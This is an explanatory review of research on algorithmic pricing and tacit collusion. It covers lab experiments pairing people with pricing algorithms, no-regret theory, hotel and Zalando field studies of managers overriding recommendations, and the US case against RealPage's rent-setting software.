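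Cyclic undercutting raises a person's profit against two algorithms but lowers it against one. A seller who matches two algorithms at a price of 4 serves 20 of the 60 customers and earns 80 per round. One who alternates between 3 and 1 earns 180 in one round and 20 in the next, or 100 on average. Yet the estimated share of participants who undercut cyclically was the same in both markets. They may not have noticed the difference in incentives, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate response to it.

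In markets with one algorithm and two people, neither person could restore the high price of 4 alone. After someone undercut it, the algorithm would return to 4 only once all three sellers had charged 1 in the same round, and both people then had to charge 4 as well. Most pairs did not manage this, and prices stayed near 1.

This probably explains much of the contrast with the results of Normann and Sternberg, whose algorithm also shared the market with two people. Their algorithm responded to a single cooperating rival half the time, while Werner's required unanimity. Their participants also had only two prices to choose from, which makes it easier to coordinate.

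Werner also ran markets with one person and two more sophisticated algorithms that used longer punishments. Nobody could exploit these algorithms, and the person's best response was to cooperate at a price of 4. Yet prices were lower in every game than with the simple rule, probably because people found the algorithms harder to understand. If so, a software company that wants its customers to sustain high prices alongside human rivals has a reason to keep its algorithms easy to understand.

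Prices in human-only markets also depend on the players' experience. In markets of three people, the average price rose from 1.57 in the first game to 2.40 in the third, about the same as in the simulated three-algorithm markets. A study of beginners would therefore exaggerate how much more collusive the average learning algorithm is than people.

### Faster collusion or less of it

Results from other experiments differ on whether one person and one algorithm collude better than two people. Schauer and Schnurr (2022), in *Competition Between Human and Artificial Intelligence in Digital Markets*, report preliminary results from a market in which sellers could change their prices in near real time. A person and a self-learning algorithm colluded tacitly, but less than two people or two algorithms did.

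This differs somewhat from Werner's result for two sellers, where a mixed pair charged about as much as two people did. One possible reason is that Schauer and Schnurr planned for their algorithm to keep learning during the experiment. A person facing it would then have had to adapt to a changing rule, while Werner's participants could work out a fixed one.

*Algorithmic Collusion in Cournot Duopoly Market* (2018) reports an older experiment in which the algorithm earned more than its human rival, unlike the algorithm in the three-seller experiment by Normann and Sternberg. One person and one algorithm chose quantities instead of prices. They reached a collusive outcome after about 400 rounds, compared with about 800 for pairs of people in an earlier study with the same market. Once they had reached it, the algorithm earned 70.3 per round and the person 64.8, while each seller in the human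 pairs had earned 68.5.

The comparison across two studies is weak evidence that algorithms speed up collusion, but it does show how long people may need to settle into a pattern. Werner's longest game had 25 rounds, which might be too few for some pairs to learn to cooperate.

### A seller with no regret

Each of these experiments tested one or two algorithms, and a better one might have kept prices higher. In *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) look for a limit that holds for every possible algorithm. In their model, N sellers offer an identical product that costs nothing to make. Prices run from 0 to 1, and the cheapest seller serves the whole market. The monopoly price is 1 and the competitive price is close to 0.

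At first, every seller uses an algorithm. The algorithms' strategies form an equilibrium of the repeated game, so no seller could gain more than a negligible amount by switching strategies. Then one seller's manager starts setting prices by hand. Collina and colleagues assume that the manager uses a no-regret strategy.

Regret is what a seller would have earned by charging the best single price in every round, minus what the seller did earn. Suppose one customer buys in each of ten rounds, and the rivals' lowest price is 10 in five rounds and 4 in the other five. With whole-number prices, the best single price is 9, which would win five sales and earn 45, while a price of 3 would win all ten sales but earn only 30. A seller who earned 35 therefore has a regret of 10, or 1 per round.

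In symbols, let pₜ be the seller's price in round t, qₜ the rivals' prices, and u the resulting profit. Over T rounds,

regret = max_p Σₜ u(p, qₜ) − Σₜ u(pₜ, qₜ).

A strategy is no-regret if its regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the rivals do. A seller can achieve this with fairly simple methods, such as mostly choosing the prices that have worked best so far while occasionally trying others.

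The definition of regret holds rivals' prices fixed, even though rivals might have responded to a different price by cutting their own. A no-regret seller whose rivals always charge 1 will therefore learn to undercut them, even if a far-sighted seller would fear retaliation.

### Why one such seller lowers the price

If all sellers earned the same before the manager took over, the average market price afterwards is at most

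(1 + ln N) / N,

where ln is the natural logarithm. This holds when the game is long and sellers can choose among many closely spaced prices. The argument has four steps:

1. All sellers together earn at most 1 per round, so each originally earned at most 1/N.
2. The manager cannot earn noticeably more than 1/N after taking over. Otherwise switching to manual pricing would have been profitable from the start, and the algorithms would not have been in equilibrium.
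3. Let F(p) be the share of rounds in which the rivals' lowest price is above p. By always charging p, the manager would have won all those rounds and earned at least p × F(p) per round. Since the manager has no regret, this cannot exceed 1/N, so F(p) is at most 1/(Np).
4. The average of the rivals' lowest price equals the area under F(p) between 0 and 1. The part below p = 1/N contributes at most 1/N, because F(p) cannot exceed 1. The rest contributes at most (1/N) × ln N. Customers pay the lowest price in the market, so the market price cannot be higher than the sum of the two parts.

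The algorithms can deter a seller from leaving only if leaving is unprofitable. Against someone who would take advantage of high prices, this requires them to charge low prices much of the time.

Collina and colleagues prove that one departure has this kind of effect, up to a constant factor, whenever the seller who leaves is in the lower half of the profit ranking. The formula is exact for the lowest earner, but other sellers in the lower half may have earned more than 1/N of the profit, which weakens the limit. With ten sellers, for example, four might earn nothing while the other six share the profit equally, so one seller in the lower half earns 1/6 of the profit. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the same four steps to this most unequal case.

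| Number of sellers | Highest price if profits were equal | Highest price in the most unequal case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

The limit is weakest in markets with few sellers, where tacit collusion is already most likely. With two sellers, one independent person guarantees only that the price falls 15 percent below the monopoly level.

Algorithms need the right punishment for undercutting to keep the price this high. If they responded to the first undercut by charging 0 forever, the market price would collapse. If they charged 1/N instead, undercutting would still not be profitable, but the manager would learn to charge slightly less than 1/N and win every round. In the best design, only one rival punishes the manager. It draws its prices at random so that almost any price the manager chooses earns about 1/N. This makes it possible to steer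 the manager towards a price just below 1, and the average market price reaches the limit.

Having the highest earner switch from an algorithm to manual pricing may have no effect. Suppose that one seller always charges slightly less than 1 and makes every sale, while all the others charge 1 and threaten only each other. If that seller's manager takes over pricing, the best single price is still just below 1, so the market price doesn't change. Collina and colleagues therefore suggest that a regulator might gain more from ensuring that low-profit sellers price independently than from concentrating on the most profitable ones.

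### Several people at once

If M sellers set their prices by hand and all use no-regret strategies, the market price is at most

M / e^(M−1),

where e is about 2.718. This limit is 0.74 with two such people, 0.41 with three, 0.20 with four and 0.09 with five. It does not depend on how many algorithms are in the market or whether their strategies form an equilibrium.

The proof uses the same idea as before. If the market price is P, at least one of the M people earns no more than P/M. Putting P/M in place of 1/N in the last two steps gives

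P ≤ (P/M) × [1 + ln(M/P)],

and solving for P gives the limit. For M = 1 the formula gives 1, which says nothing about the price. The stronger result for a single person relies on the assumption that the algorithms were in equilibrium before that person left.

### Whether people price this way

The no-regret assumption comes from research on auctions, and most of the people in Werner's experiment do not fit it. In markets with one person and one algorithm, an estimated 61 percent of participants always charged 4 in the last game. Each earned 120 per round once the algorithm also charged 4. If the algorithm's prices had stayed the same, always charging 3 would have earned them 180. Their regret was therefore 60 per round, and it would not have shrunk however long they played.

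The participants who alternated between 3 and 1 pass the test. They earned 105 per round on average, whereas the best single price against the same sequence of algorithm prices would have earned 90. Always charging 1 fails the test, because a constant price of 3 would have earned more against the algorithm, which returned to 4 every other round. By this measure, only about three in ten participants behaved like the independent seller in the model.

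The theory describes a seller who takes advantage of rivals' high prices whenever they occur. A more patient person may see that cooperation is more profitable and help keep prices high. Giving the pricing decision to a manager instead of an algorithm is not enough to protect competition if the manager follows the same long-term logic.

Collina and colleagues see their results as support for the earlier experiments. They describe a 2023 version of Schauer and Schnurr's work as showing that coordination problems can make prices lower in mixed markets than in human-only ones. But their own limits compare a mixed market with a fully automated one, so these limits do not show whether adding an algorithm to a market of people will raise prices, as it did in Normann and Sternberg's experiment, or lower them.

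### Algorithms that tolerate an undercutter

The limit for a single departure no longer applies if the algorithms can adapt to the departure. Collina and colleagues analyse a second version of the model in which the remaining algorithms have information about who left and what strategy that person uses, and settle into a new equilibrium. The market price can then stay close to 1 regardless of the number of sellers.

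To achieve this, the algorithms charge 1 and threaten to punish one another, but never the person, for undercutting. The person learns to charge slightly less than 1 and wins every sale. No algorithm gains from undercutting too, since it would get at most one good round before the others cut their prices to 0. The second step of the earlier argument no longer applies, because the algorithms don't have to keep the person's profit down to 1/N and can let the person earn nearly everything.

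The firms that own the algorithms would then sell nothing, and would soon have reason to replace their software. However, Collina and colleagues show that in markets of at least four sellers, the algorithms can keep a share of the profit that does not vanish as the number of sellers grows. All but one of them keep their price at 1, and the remaining one competes with the person by varying its price at random.

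Collina and colleagues think that self-learning programs whose strategies are fixed after training are unlikely to adapt in this way, but that more capable language models might. Language models that set prices from a record of past rounds, as in the experiment by Fish and colleagues, have the information needed to notice a rival who habitually undercuts them. Whether they would tolerate that rival is less clear, because the models in that experiment tended to follow a rival's price down, though only by a small fraction of the cut.

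In a straightforward test with people, researchers could place one human seller among several language models, tell the models in half of the markets which seller is human, and compare the prices. If prices were higher where the models were told, hiding which sellers set prices by hand would help protect competition.

### When only one petrol station has software

In a field study of German petrol stations, Assad and colleagues found that margins in markets with two stations rose only after both had adopted pricing software. Werner notes the similarity to his own two-seller markets, where prices stayed at the level of all-human markets when one seller was an algorithm and came close to the monopoly price when both were.

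The timing of the increase also suggests that the algorithms had to learn to coordinate. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024), describing an early version of the study, reports that adoption had no effect at first and that prices and margins then gradually settled at a high level. Assad and colleagues inferred that the algorithms had learned to collude tacitly. Better demand forecasts would explain this pattern less well, since a station should benefit from them soon after adoption, whether or not its rival has the same software.

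But the comparison does not prove that a person kept prices down. The station without the new software may have followed a simple rule or its head office's instructions. The researchers also could not observe the exact algorithms, so, unlike Werner with his simulations, they could not check whether the algorithms punished undercutting.

There is less reason to expect one seller without software to have the same effect in larger markets. Werner's three-seller results rose and fell with the number of algorithms, and he cites a study by Hanspach and colleagues of the Dutch online retailer bol.com in which outcomes also varied with that number. For markets of two, however, the field and laboratory evidence both indicate that prices rise only when the second seller adopts the software. An authority that found no price increase after the first station bought it could easily conclude, wrongly, that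 letting the other station buy it would also be harmless.

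## How closely managers follow recommendations at work

Participants in the override experiments had one price to set and little else to do. Managers at work may be responsible for thousands of prices, and pricing is often a small part of their job. Whether they disturb an algorithm's coordination depends partly on how often they act on its recommendations.

The obvious measure is the acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that managers put into effect unchanged. The same managers can have a very high or very low rate, depending on which recommendations are included in the total. The difference is large at the nine hotels that Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023) studied in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*.

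### Nine hotels with the same adviser

The nine hotels were family-run, with about 50 rooms each, and eight were in resorts. They paid a fixed fee to a European revenue-management company, whose algorithm recommended a price for each type of room on each arrival date. The algorithm's inputs included bookings, weather, local events and competitors' prices.

A manager who logged in saw the current price next to the recommended one. Accepting the recommendation took a single click, while setting any other price required opening another screen and typing it in. If the manager did nothing, the current price stayed in place.

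The data contain almost 6 million daily observations from about 14 months. The main analysis uses the one-third of observations in which the manager's last price had matched the recommendation. In this sample, managers who changed a price copied the recommendation 84 percent of the time. This rose to 95 percent when the recommendation had moved by at least 10 percent since the last price change.

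In the full sample, the two figures are 66.5 and 86 percent. These probably describe the hotels as a whole better, because the main sample excludes cases where the manager had already departed from the algorithm's price.

### What the copying rate leaves out

All these percentages are shares of price changes. On average, the recommendation for a room changed every 7 days and its actual price every 35 days. In 35 days the algorithm therefore produced about five recommendations, and the manager changed the price once. If managers copied the recommendation in 84 percent of those changes, the share of recommendations that took effect unchanged was

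0.84 / 5 ≈ 17 percent.

Elsewhere, Garcia and colleagues report about four recommendations for every price change, which would put the share of recommendations used at 21 percent. By either estimate, managers left about four in five of the algorithm's recommendations unused, even though they copied more than four in five of their price changes from it.

A recommendation may go unused because the manager considered it and preferred the old price, or because nobody logged in before the next recommendation replaced it, so an unused recommendation was not necessarily rejected.

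Managers were more likely to act on large changes in the recommendation. The chance that they would change a price on a given day was below 1 percent if the recommendation had not moved since the last price change, and about 14 percent if it had moved by at least 10 percent. Even at a constant 14 percent a day, about a third of the prices would still be unchanged after a week.

The daily rates also affect how to interpret the 95 percent figure. Managers entered their own price on about 0.6 percent of all days and about 0.7 percent of days with a large recommended change. One-click acceptance, however, rose from about 3 to 14 percent of days. Large recommended changes thus led to many more acceptances without making managers noticeably less likely to choose their own price.

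### Attention and the single click

Garcia and colleagues explain this pattern with a model of a manager whose time is scarce. All prices in the model are percentage changes since the last update. The most profitable change is

p* = x + y + z,

where x is what the algorithm knows, y is what comes to the manager's mind on looking at the price, and z is what the manager could find out by thinking harder. (The paper's example of y is that the hotel's chef is on leave.) If the manager changes the price by p, the hotel loses profit in proportion to (p − p*)².

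The manager sees the recommended change r and has these options:

1. Leave the price alone, at no cost in time.
2. Pay an attention cost c₁, learn y and copy the recommendation.
3. Pay c₁ and a further thinking cost c₂, learn z as well and set any price.

Both costs are higher on busy days. The loss from an outdated price grows with the square of the error, so it quadruples when the error doubles. A large recommended change can therefore get even a busy manager to act, and busy managers prefer accepting it with a single click to working out a price themselves. In this model, managers copy large changes more often because they have less time, even if they trust the algorithm no more than usual.

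Managers at these hotels were most likely to accept a recommended change as it stood when the change was large. This contradicts earlier models of advice, in which people accept minor recommendations without review and examine major ones themselves. Some pricing companies apply the algorithm's changes automatically within a set range and ask for approval only outside it. That arrangement reserves human attention for the largest changes, where these managers were least likely to intervene.

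Garcia and colleagues also cite a study by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca of a large fashion retailer, where the number of prices managers had to set strongly influenced how closely they followed recommendations.

### Why an adviser exaggerates

The hotels and the revenue-management company both want the hotels to earn more, since the company advertises its clients' results. But they disagree about how often to change prices, because each change takes time for the manager but not for the software. The company can get managers to act sooner by exaggerating how far prices should move.

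In the model, the algorithm recommends r = x / λ, where x is the change that its information justifies. Garcia and colleagues estimate that λ is 0.83 for the nine hotels together, so recommended changes are about 1.2 times as large as x. For individual hotels, the reported values of λ imply factors between about 1.1 and 1.7, although the paper's introduction gives a range of 1.05 to 1.5.

Suppose the algorithm's information justifies an increase of 10 percent, but it recommends 12 percent. A manager who copies the recommendation overshoots by two percentage points. Such errors limit how much the company benefits from exaggeration. But the company cannot simply switch to honest recommendations, because managers have learned to discount what it recommends and would read 10 percent as only 8.3.

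When managers set their own price, it moved by 0.72 percent for each 1 percent change in the recommendation. The estimated exaggeration factor is 1.2, lower than the 1.39 (1 / 0.72) that this pass-through seems to imply, because managers set their own price mainly when they disagree with the recommendation.

Suppose a manager sees a recommendation of 12 percent and correctly guesses that the algorithm's information justifies 10. If local news justifies two points more, copying the recommendation is about right and the manager has no reason to think further. If the news justifies three points less, copying would overshoot by five points, so the manager is more likely to work out a price and end up near 7 percent. Changes typed in by hand therefore fall short of recommendations by more than the exaggeration alone would explain.

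Pass-through rises to 0.97 if copied changes are included, far above the 0.22 and 0.57 that Hunold and Werner measured in the laboratory. But their figures cover every round, while the hotel figure covers only days on which a manager changed the price, so it leaves out every recommendation that led to no change.

Garcia and colleagues inferred the exaggeration, because they had no access to the algorithm and could not observe the most profitable price. Cautious managers might also follow advice only partly, although the researchers argue that other models fit the whole pattern less well.

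The exaggeration also went in both directions. Recommended prices were about equal to actual prices on average, and managers copied increases and decreases equally often, so there is no sign that the algorithm raised the hotels' general price level.

### What the hotels would gain from delegation

Garcia and colleagues estimate that fully delegating pricing to the algorithm would reduce the hotels' losses from wrong prices by 4 to 36 percent compared with never changing a price. Managers who received recommendations reduced these losses by only about 1 to 3 percent. About 80 percent of the gain from delegation would come from changing prices more often.

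In the model, the gain from delegating to an honest algorithm equals the algorithm's share of all the information relevant to the price. Managers at every hotel could therefore have found out more than the algorithm knew, but they seldom had time.

These estimates explain why a hotel might want to let the algorithm decide without a manager, regardless of the effect on competition. However, the estimates depend on the model, and the hotels never tried this. Garcia and colleagues suggest that managers may keep control because they distrust the algorithm, and that a software company may prefer to give recommendations because the person who makes the final decision usually takes the blame for mistakes.

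### When the algorithm's price is the default

At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, the algorithm's price takes effect unless someone changes it. Each week the company's software forecasts demand for every product in every country at 15 possible discounts and chooses a discount between 0 and 70 percent.

Category managers, who oversee product groups such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override the choice, but only to lower the price. They have to propose the same discount for every country. Pricing managers then approve or reject these proposals in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check whether the overall discount level suits their country's targets and do not examine individual prices.

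Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, report that overrides accounted for about 7 percent of daily price observations, 15 percent of revenue and 7 percent of profit. The algorithm's price therefore stood in about 93 percent of observations, but this is a poor measure of agreement because the average product category contains about 39,000 products, too many for anyone to have considered each one.

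The researchers ran two experiments covering about 700,000 products. The company let managers' overrides take effect as usual for one randomly chosen group of products and blocked them for the other. The first experiment covered only the half of overrides ranked lowest by a forecast of profit margins, while the second covered all overrides.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
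| Products | 32,897 | about 650,000 |
| Countries | 12 | 8 |
| Duration | 15 days | 13 days |
| Overrides blocked | From the lower-ranked half | All |
| Effect of blocking on price | +30% | +14% |
| Effect on units sold | −65% | −39% |
| Effect on revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Effect on profit | +237% | Not significant |

(For the second experiment, the table shows effects only for products with an approved override.)

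The increase of 237 percent is less dramatic than it looks because the base was probably small. The base is what the same products would have earned with the overrides in place, and that figure was negative for one of the two quality groups.

In the second experiment, the average effect combined two effects that seemed to be opposite. Blocking the overrides that the forecast ranked in the upper half reduced profit, while blocking those in the lower half seemed to increase it, though the increase was not statistically significant. Huelden and colleagues conclude that the company should block only the overrides forecast to do badly. They think that good overrides reflect knowledge of fashion trends that the algorithm lacks, and that bad ones often come from applying the same discount to very different countries.

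Customers would see this differently. Every override was a price cut, so a filter that blocks unprofitable overrides leaves some customers paying more.

The algorithm may also have offset part of the change. Across the whole product range in the second experiment, blocking overrides lowered prices very slightly. Huelden and colleagues believe that the algorithm cut other prices to keep the overall level at its target. If so, managers who lower some prices could also cause the algorithm to raise others.

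### How overrides change the algorithm's data

An override can also affect later recommendations, because the algorithm learns from the sales that follow. Chen, Cohen, Miao and Wang found that a manager and an algorithm together can outperform either alone, according to *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a summary from CRA, the consultancy where one of the four researchers works. This requires the manager's judgement to differ enough from the algorithm's to produce useful data, without being so biased that it makes the prices worse. Early overrides help mostly by improving what the algorithm learns, and later ones by correcting its errors.

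Suppose a hotel's algorithm always recommends a price of 100 and the manager always accepts. The records then show demand only at that price. If the manager sometimes charges 80 for reasons unrelated to demand, the algorithm can compare sales at the two prices.

But managers usually have a reason for an override. Suppose the hotel sells 40 rooms at 100 on a busy night. On a quiet night it would sell 20 at that price, so the manager charges 80 and sells 30. The cut sells 10 more rooms, but an algorithm that doesn't distinguish quiet nights from busy ones has data showing 40 rooms sold at 100 and 30 at 80. It may infer that lower prices don't attract guests, and recommend higher ones.

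*Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) examines whether the manager's or the algorithm's decision produced the result when a manager overrides a price. It covers programs that try different prices and gradually favour those that earn more. It argues that because a person must approve prices, a property's older pricing records are valid for preparing such a program without the usual statistical correction for data collected under a different pricing policy. This argument is less convincing where managers act on information missing from the records, as in the hotel example.

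In Wu and Zeevi's model, prices can get stuck above the competitive level if sellers experiment too little. Overrides that add variety to prices might also reduce this risk by supplying the missing experiments. None of these works tests this effect with competing sellers whose managers can override recommendations.

Overrides can also help when the algorithm's data are poor. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, analyse a manager who charges the algorithm's price unless it exceeds a personal limit, in which case the manager charges the limit. In their example, the software recommends $5.10 per gallon of petrol, but the manager charges $5.00 because the station around the corner charges $4.80. They prove that such a limit usually has no benefit if the algorithm keeps improving with more data. The limit can raise profit if the algorithm overlooks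 competitors, assumes the wrong relationship between price and demand, or learns from faulty records.

Such a limit keeps prices down only if the neighbouring station charges little. If software had also led that station to charge $5.10, a manager who allowed a margin of 20 cents would accept $5.10.

### Compliance and coordination

Neither field study measures coordination. Garcia and colleagues measure how closely managers follow recommendations. They chose hotels that were not next to another client of the same company, to reduce the chance of algorithmic collusion. Huelden and colleagues measure how overrides affect one retailer's prices and profits, but not how its rivals respond. The work on learning from overrides and on price limits is also about how a single firm can price better.

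The laboratory experiments by Normann and colleagues and by Hunold and Werner measure coordination by comparing prices with those in a human-only market. A field study would need a similar comparison to measure it, such as prices at neighbouring hotels before and after both adopted the same adviser.

Still, the hotel data suggest which kinds of coordination busy managers could carry out. If two neighbouring hotels received the same recommendations and each independently applied a fifth of them, both would apply the same recommendation only 4 percent of the time. A scheme that required both to cut prices quickly after an undercut would hardly work.

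A steady high price would be much easier to sustain, because each manager would have to accept it only once and then do nothing. Prices can therefore be uncompetitive even when managers rarely use recommendations, and a high copying rate is not evidence of collusion.

### Commitment and the power to override

An algorithm can raise prices by committing its owner to a response. If a seller's software always matches the rival's price, the rival knows that undercutting will win no customers. In *Pricing with algorithms*, Lamba and Zhuk (2022) study two sellers whose algorithms respond quickly to each other's prices but can be revised only at random times, so each algorithm binds its owner until the next revision. With only two possible prices and standard assumptions about profit, the monopoly price is the only equilibrium outcome. With more prices, both sellers still earn more than under competition.

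A manager who can override the algorithm at any time may undo this commitment. *Algorithmic Competition, with Humans* (2022), by Matthew Leisten, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, studies this problem. As Collina and colleagues describe his model, a pricing algorithm responds to the other sellers' prices within a static game. Because the game has no later rounds in which sellers could punish an undercut, the algorithm's response has to keep prices up by itself.

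A simple example shows what an override can change in such a game. Two hotels, A and B, have no costs. If A charges a and B charges b, A sells 12 − 2a + b rooms and B sells 12 − 2b + a. If they set their prices independently and at the same time, each charges 4 and earns 32. If both charge the monopoly price of 6, each earns 36.

Now suppose A's algorithm always matches B's price and B knows this. If B chooses a price p, both hotels charge p and each earns p × (12 − p). B earns the most by choosing 6, so the algorithm produces the monopoly price without any threat of future punishment.

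If A's manager can override the algorithm after seeing B's price, the price of 6 no longer holds. The manager's best reply to 6 is 4.50, which earns A 40.50 instead of 36 and leaves B with 27. B expects this and charges about 4.29, and A charges about 4.07. The override removes most of the price increase, and the rest comes from A's ability to respond after B has set its price. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) describes the same effect of speed, in which both firms charge more than the competitive price but the faster one undercuts the slower one.

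This conclusion assumes that overriding is free. In the example, A's gain from overriding a matched price p is

1.125 × (p − 4)².

If an override takes more time and effort than this is worth to the manager, the manager doesn't override the algorithm. B can then raise the price until an override is just worthwhile.

| Matched price | Override cost that sustains it | Cost as a share of A's profit |
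|---|---|---|
| 4.50 | 0.28 | 0.8% |
| 5.00 | 1.13 | 3.2% |
| 5.50 | 2.53 | 7.1% |
| 6.00 | 4.50 | 12.5% |

An override cost of about 3 percent of profit is enough to sustain a price halfway between competition and monopoly. The attention costs that Garcia and colleagues found could therefore greatly affect competition, although the hotels they studied did not compete with other clients of the same adviser.

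The effort of reviewing prices can strengthen or weaken the commitment, depending on the default. If the algorithm's price takes effect automatically, as at Zalando, a busy manager leaves its response in place and rivals can rely on it. If each change needs approval, as at the hotels, a busy manager keeps the old price, so a rival who undercuts may face no response for weeks. Once the manager does look, the outcome depends on how much easier it is to accept the recommended price than to enter another. Rental software that makes refusal laborious widens this difference.

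An override can also leave prices high if it comes too late. A manager who reviews prices once a month cannot quickly undo a response the software makes within minutes. Even a limited commitment to the software may be enough to keep prices high. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) shows that one firm with faster pricing and an imperfect commitment can raise prices without collusion.

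The power to override doesn't restore competition if managers don't want to use it. When the hotels meet repeatedly, a manager who overrides a price of 6 gains 4.50 once. If the price then falls to 4 for good, hotel A loses 4 in every later round. A manager who values the next round's profit at least 0.53 times as much as this round's will therefore accept the price of 6, even if overriding is free and instant.

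This is the repeated-game condition from the theory of tacit collusion. The theory does not require managers to commit to following a recommendation, so their ability to override it does not rule out collusion. In the experiment by Normann and colleagues, overrides lowered prices because many participants rejected a high price that would have earned them more. Managers who know their market well may reject such prices less often.

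## Rent-setting software and the cost of refusing

In August 2024, the US Department of Justice and several states sued RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that the software coordinated the rents of landlords who should have been competing, and that RealPage had made its recommendations much harder for managers to refuse than to accept.

The Justice Department settled with RealPage in November 2025. RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing, and no court found that anyone had broken competition law, as Doane, Froeb and colleagues point out in a 2026 commentary. Most of the public information about how the software handled refusals therefore consists of allegations, although many quote RealPage's own documents and staff.

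### How the software sets a rent

RealPage has sold three rent-setting programs. YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management, share much of their code. The third, Lease Rent Options (LRO), belonged to a competitor until RealPage bought it in December 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) estimates that landlords use these programs for 4.2 million apartments, about a tenth of all US rentals.

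The amended complaint, reprinted in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), describes two stages of pricing. Every day, the software recommends a rent for each floor plan, such as all one-bedroom apartments with the same layout. After the manager accepts or replaces that rent, the software prices each apartment based on its features, how long it has been empty and the length of the lease. In YieldStar and its successor, both stages allegedly used confidential data from competing landlords, including the rents in signed leases and future vacancies. LRO relied mainly on information about competitors that landlords entered themselves.

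A manager's override applies only to the first stage of pricing. The software then adjusts the rent based on when the lease would end, and this adjustment can only raise the rent. If many leases are due to end in the same month a year from now, the software raises the price of a 12-month lease relative to an 11- or 13-month lease so that fewer apartments become available at once. The Department of Justice alleges that even a landlord who overrode every recommendation would still charge rents influenced by competitors' confidential data.

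The Department of Justice also alleged that the software's recommendations were biased upwards. According to its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the software used competitors' data to calculate a lower and an upper limit for each rent. It never recommended a rent below the lower limit but sometimes recommended one above the upper limit.

RealPage describes its software differently. In a document that Calder-Wang and Kim quote, the company says that a building's own supply and demand matter much more than competitors' rents. It acknowledges using anonymized rent data from many sources, but says it does so to estimate how strongly demand responds to price.

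### What a refusal involved

According to the Department of Justice, each morning property managers could accept the recommended rent, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different one. They could accept all the recommendations at once but had to refuse them one by one. They had to give a written reason for every refusal, even to keep the previous day's rent. RealPage told managers that the reason had to be something the model could not take into account, such as nearby construction, and not just a preference for a different rent.

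A pricing adviser, usually a RealPage employee, then reviewed the refusal. If the adviser disagreed with it, the dispute went to the regional manager, who was typically the property manager's boss. Advisers also went to the manager's superiors if the manager wanted to cut a rent that the software recommended raising. Some landlords used their own staff as advisers, but RealPage required them to complete its training and pass an exam.

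Landlords could also let the software accept its own recommendations within set limits. The default limits were 3 percent a day and 8 percent a week, so a rent of $2,000 could reach $2,160 within a week without anyone approving the increase. RealPage allegedly trained its advisers to persuade reluctant landlords to turn on automatic acceptance with the limits set to zero, which meant it accepted no changes. The advisers would then only have to persuade them to widen the limits. Within its limits, automatic acceptance comes close to full delegation, although the landlord can still turn it off.

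The department also alleged that RealPage monitored whether landlords followed its recommendations. Landlords who used its advisory service agreed to judge the software by revenue growth instead of occupancy.

RealPage called the allegations "baseless" and its products "legally compliant" in a statement quoted in Multifamily Executive's *Justice Department Sues RealPage for Alleged Algorithmic Pricing Scheme*. It also says that landlords can follow, modify or ignore its recommendations. That could be true even if every allegation about refusals is correct, because those allegations concern how much effort refusing took, not whether landlords were allowed to do it.

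### How many recommendations landlords accepted

RealPage counts a recommendation as accepted if the final rent for the floor plan is within 1 percent of it. By that definition, the average acceptance rate for new leases across all its US landlords was between 40 and 50 percent from January 2017 to June 2023. The Department of Justice also reports that nearly 60 percent of final floor-plan rents were within 2.5 percent of the recommendation, and more than 85 percent were within 5 percent. Calder-Wang and Kim cite a press report that managers accept 80 to 90 percent of recommended rents, which is about twice the rate under RealPage's own definition.

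The Justice Department argues that the narrow definition understates the software's influence. Suppose the rent is $2,000 and the software recommends $2,060. A manager who compromises on $2,035 has raised the rent because of the software, but the new rent is 1.2 percent below the recommendation, so it counts as a refusal.

But the broader measures can overstate the software's influence. A manager who rejects the increase and keeps the rent at $2,000 is only 2.9 percent below the recommendation, and so counts towards the 85 percent. Pass-through would distinguish this manager from the first, who raised the rent by $35 of the recommended $60.

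Even by the narrow definition, landlords accepted a much larger share of recommendations than the hotel managers in Garcia and colleagues' study, who implemented only about a fifth. This is likely partly because property managers had to explain in writing why they kept the old price, while hotel managers could keep it by doing nothing. The comparison is rough because the hotel figure counts only exact matches.

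Partial acceptance may also be enough to coordinate rents. Apartments differ, so a landlord who charges slightly less than competitors does not win every customer, whereas a seller who did so in the laboratory pricing games would. Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of the average response of demand implies that a building that cut its rent by 5 percent would attract roughly 16 percent more tenants, if it had room for them.

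### When a refusal is worth the trouble

Let G be what the building would gain if the manager's own rent replaced the recommended one, q the probability that the manager's superiors allow it, and k the value the manager puts on the time and scrutiny that a refusal involves. A manager who cares about the building's profit as much as the owner does will refuse only if

q × G > k.

Suppose a manager disagrees with all five of the day's recommendations. The table shows what the manager does if refusing is free, if each refusal costs $50 in time and trouble, and if superiors also overrule half of all refusals.

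| Floor plan | Gain from the manager's rent | Free refusal | Refusal costs $50 | Costs $50, half overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $15 | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| B | $40 | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| C | $70 | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| D | $120 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| E | $300 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| **Recommended rents that take effect** | | **0 of 5** | **2 of 5** | **4 of 5 on average** |

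In the last column, the manager accepts three recommendations and superiors impose, on average, one of the other two. The share of recommended rents that take effect rises from zero to 80 percent, although the manager still disagrees with every recommendation. A high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that managers agree with the software. If the manager received only a tenth of the gain as a bonus, even the $300 gain would bring just $30, less than the $50 cost of refusing.

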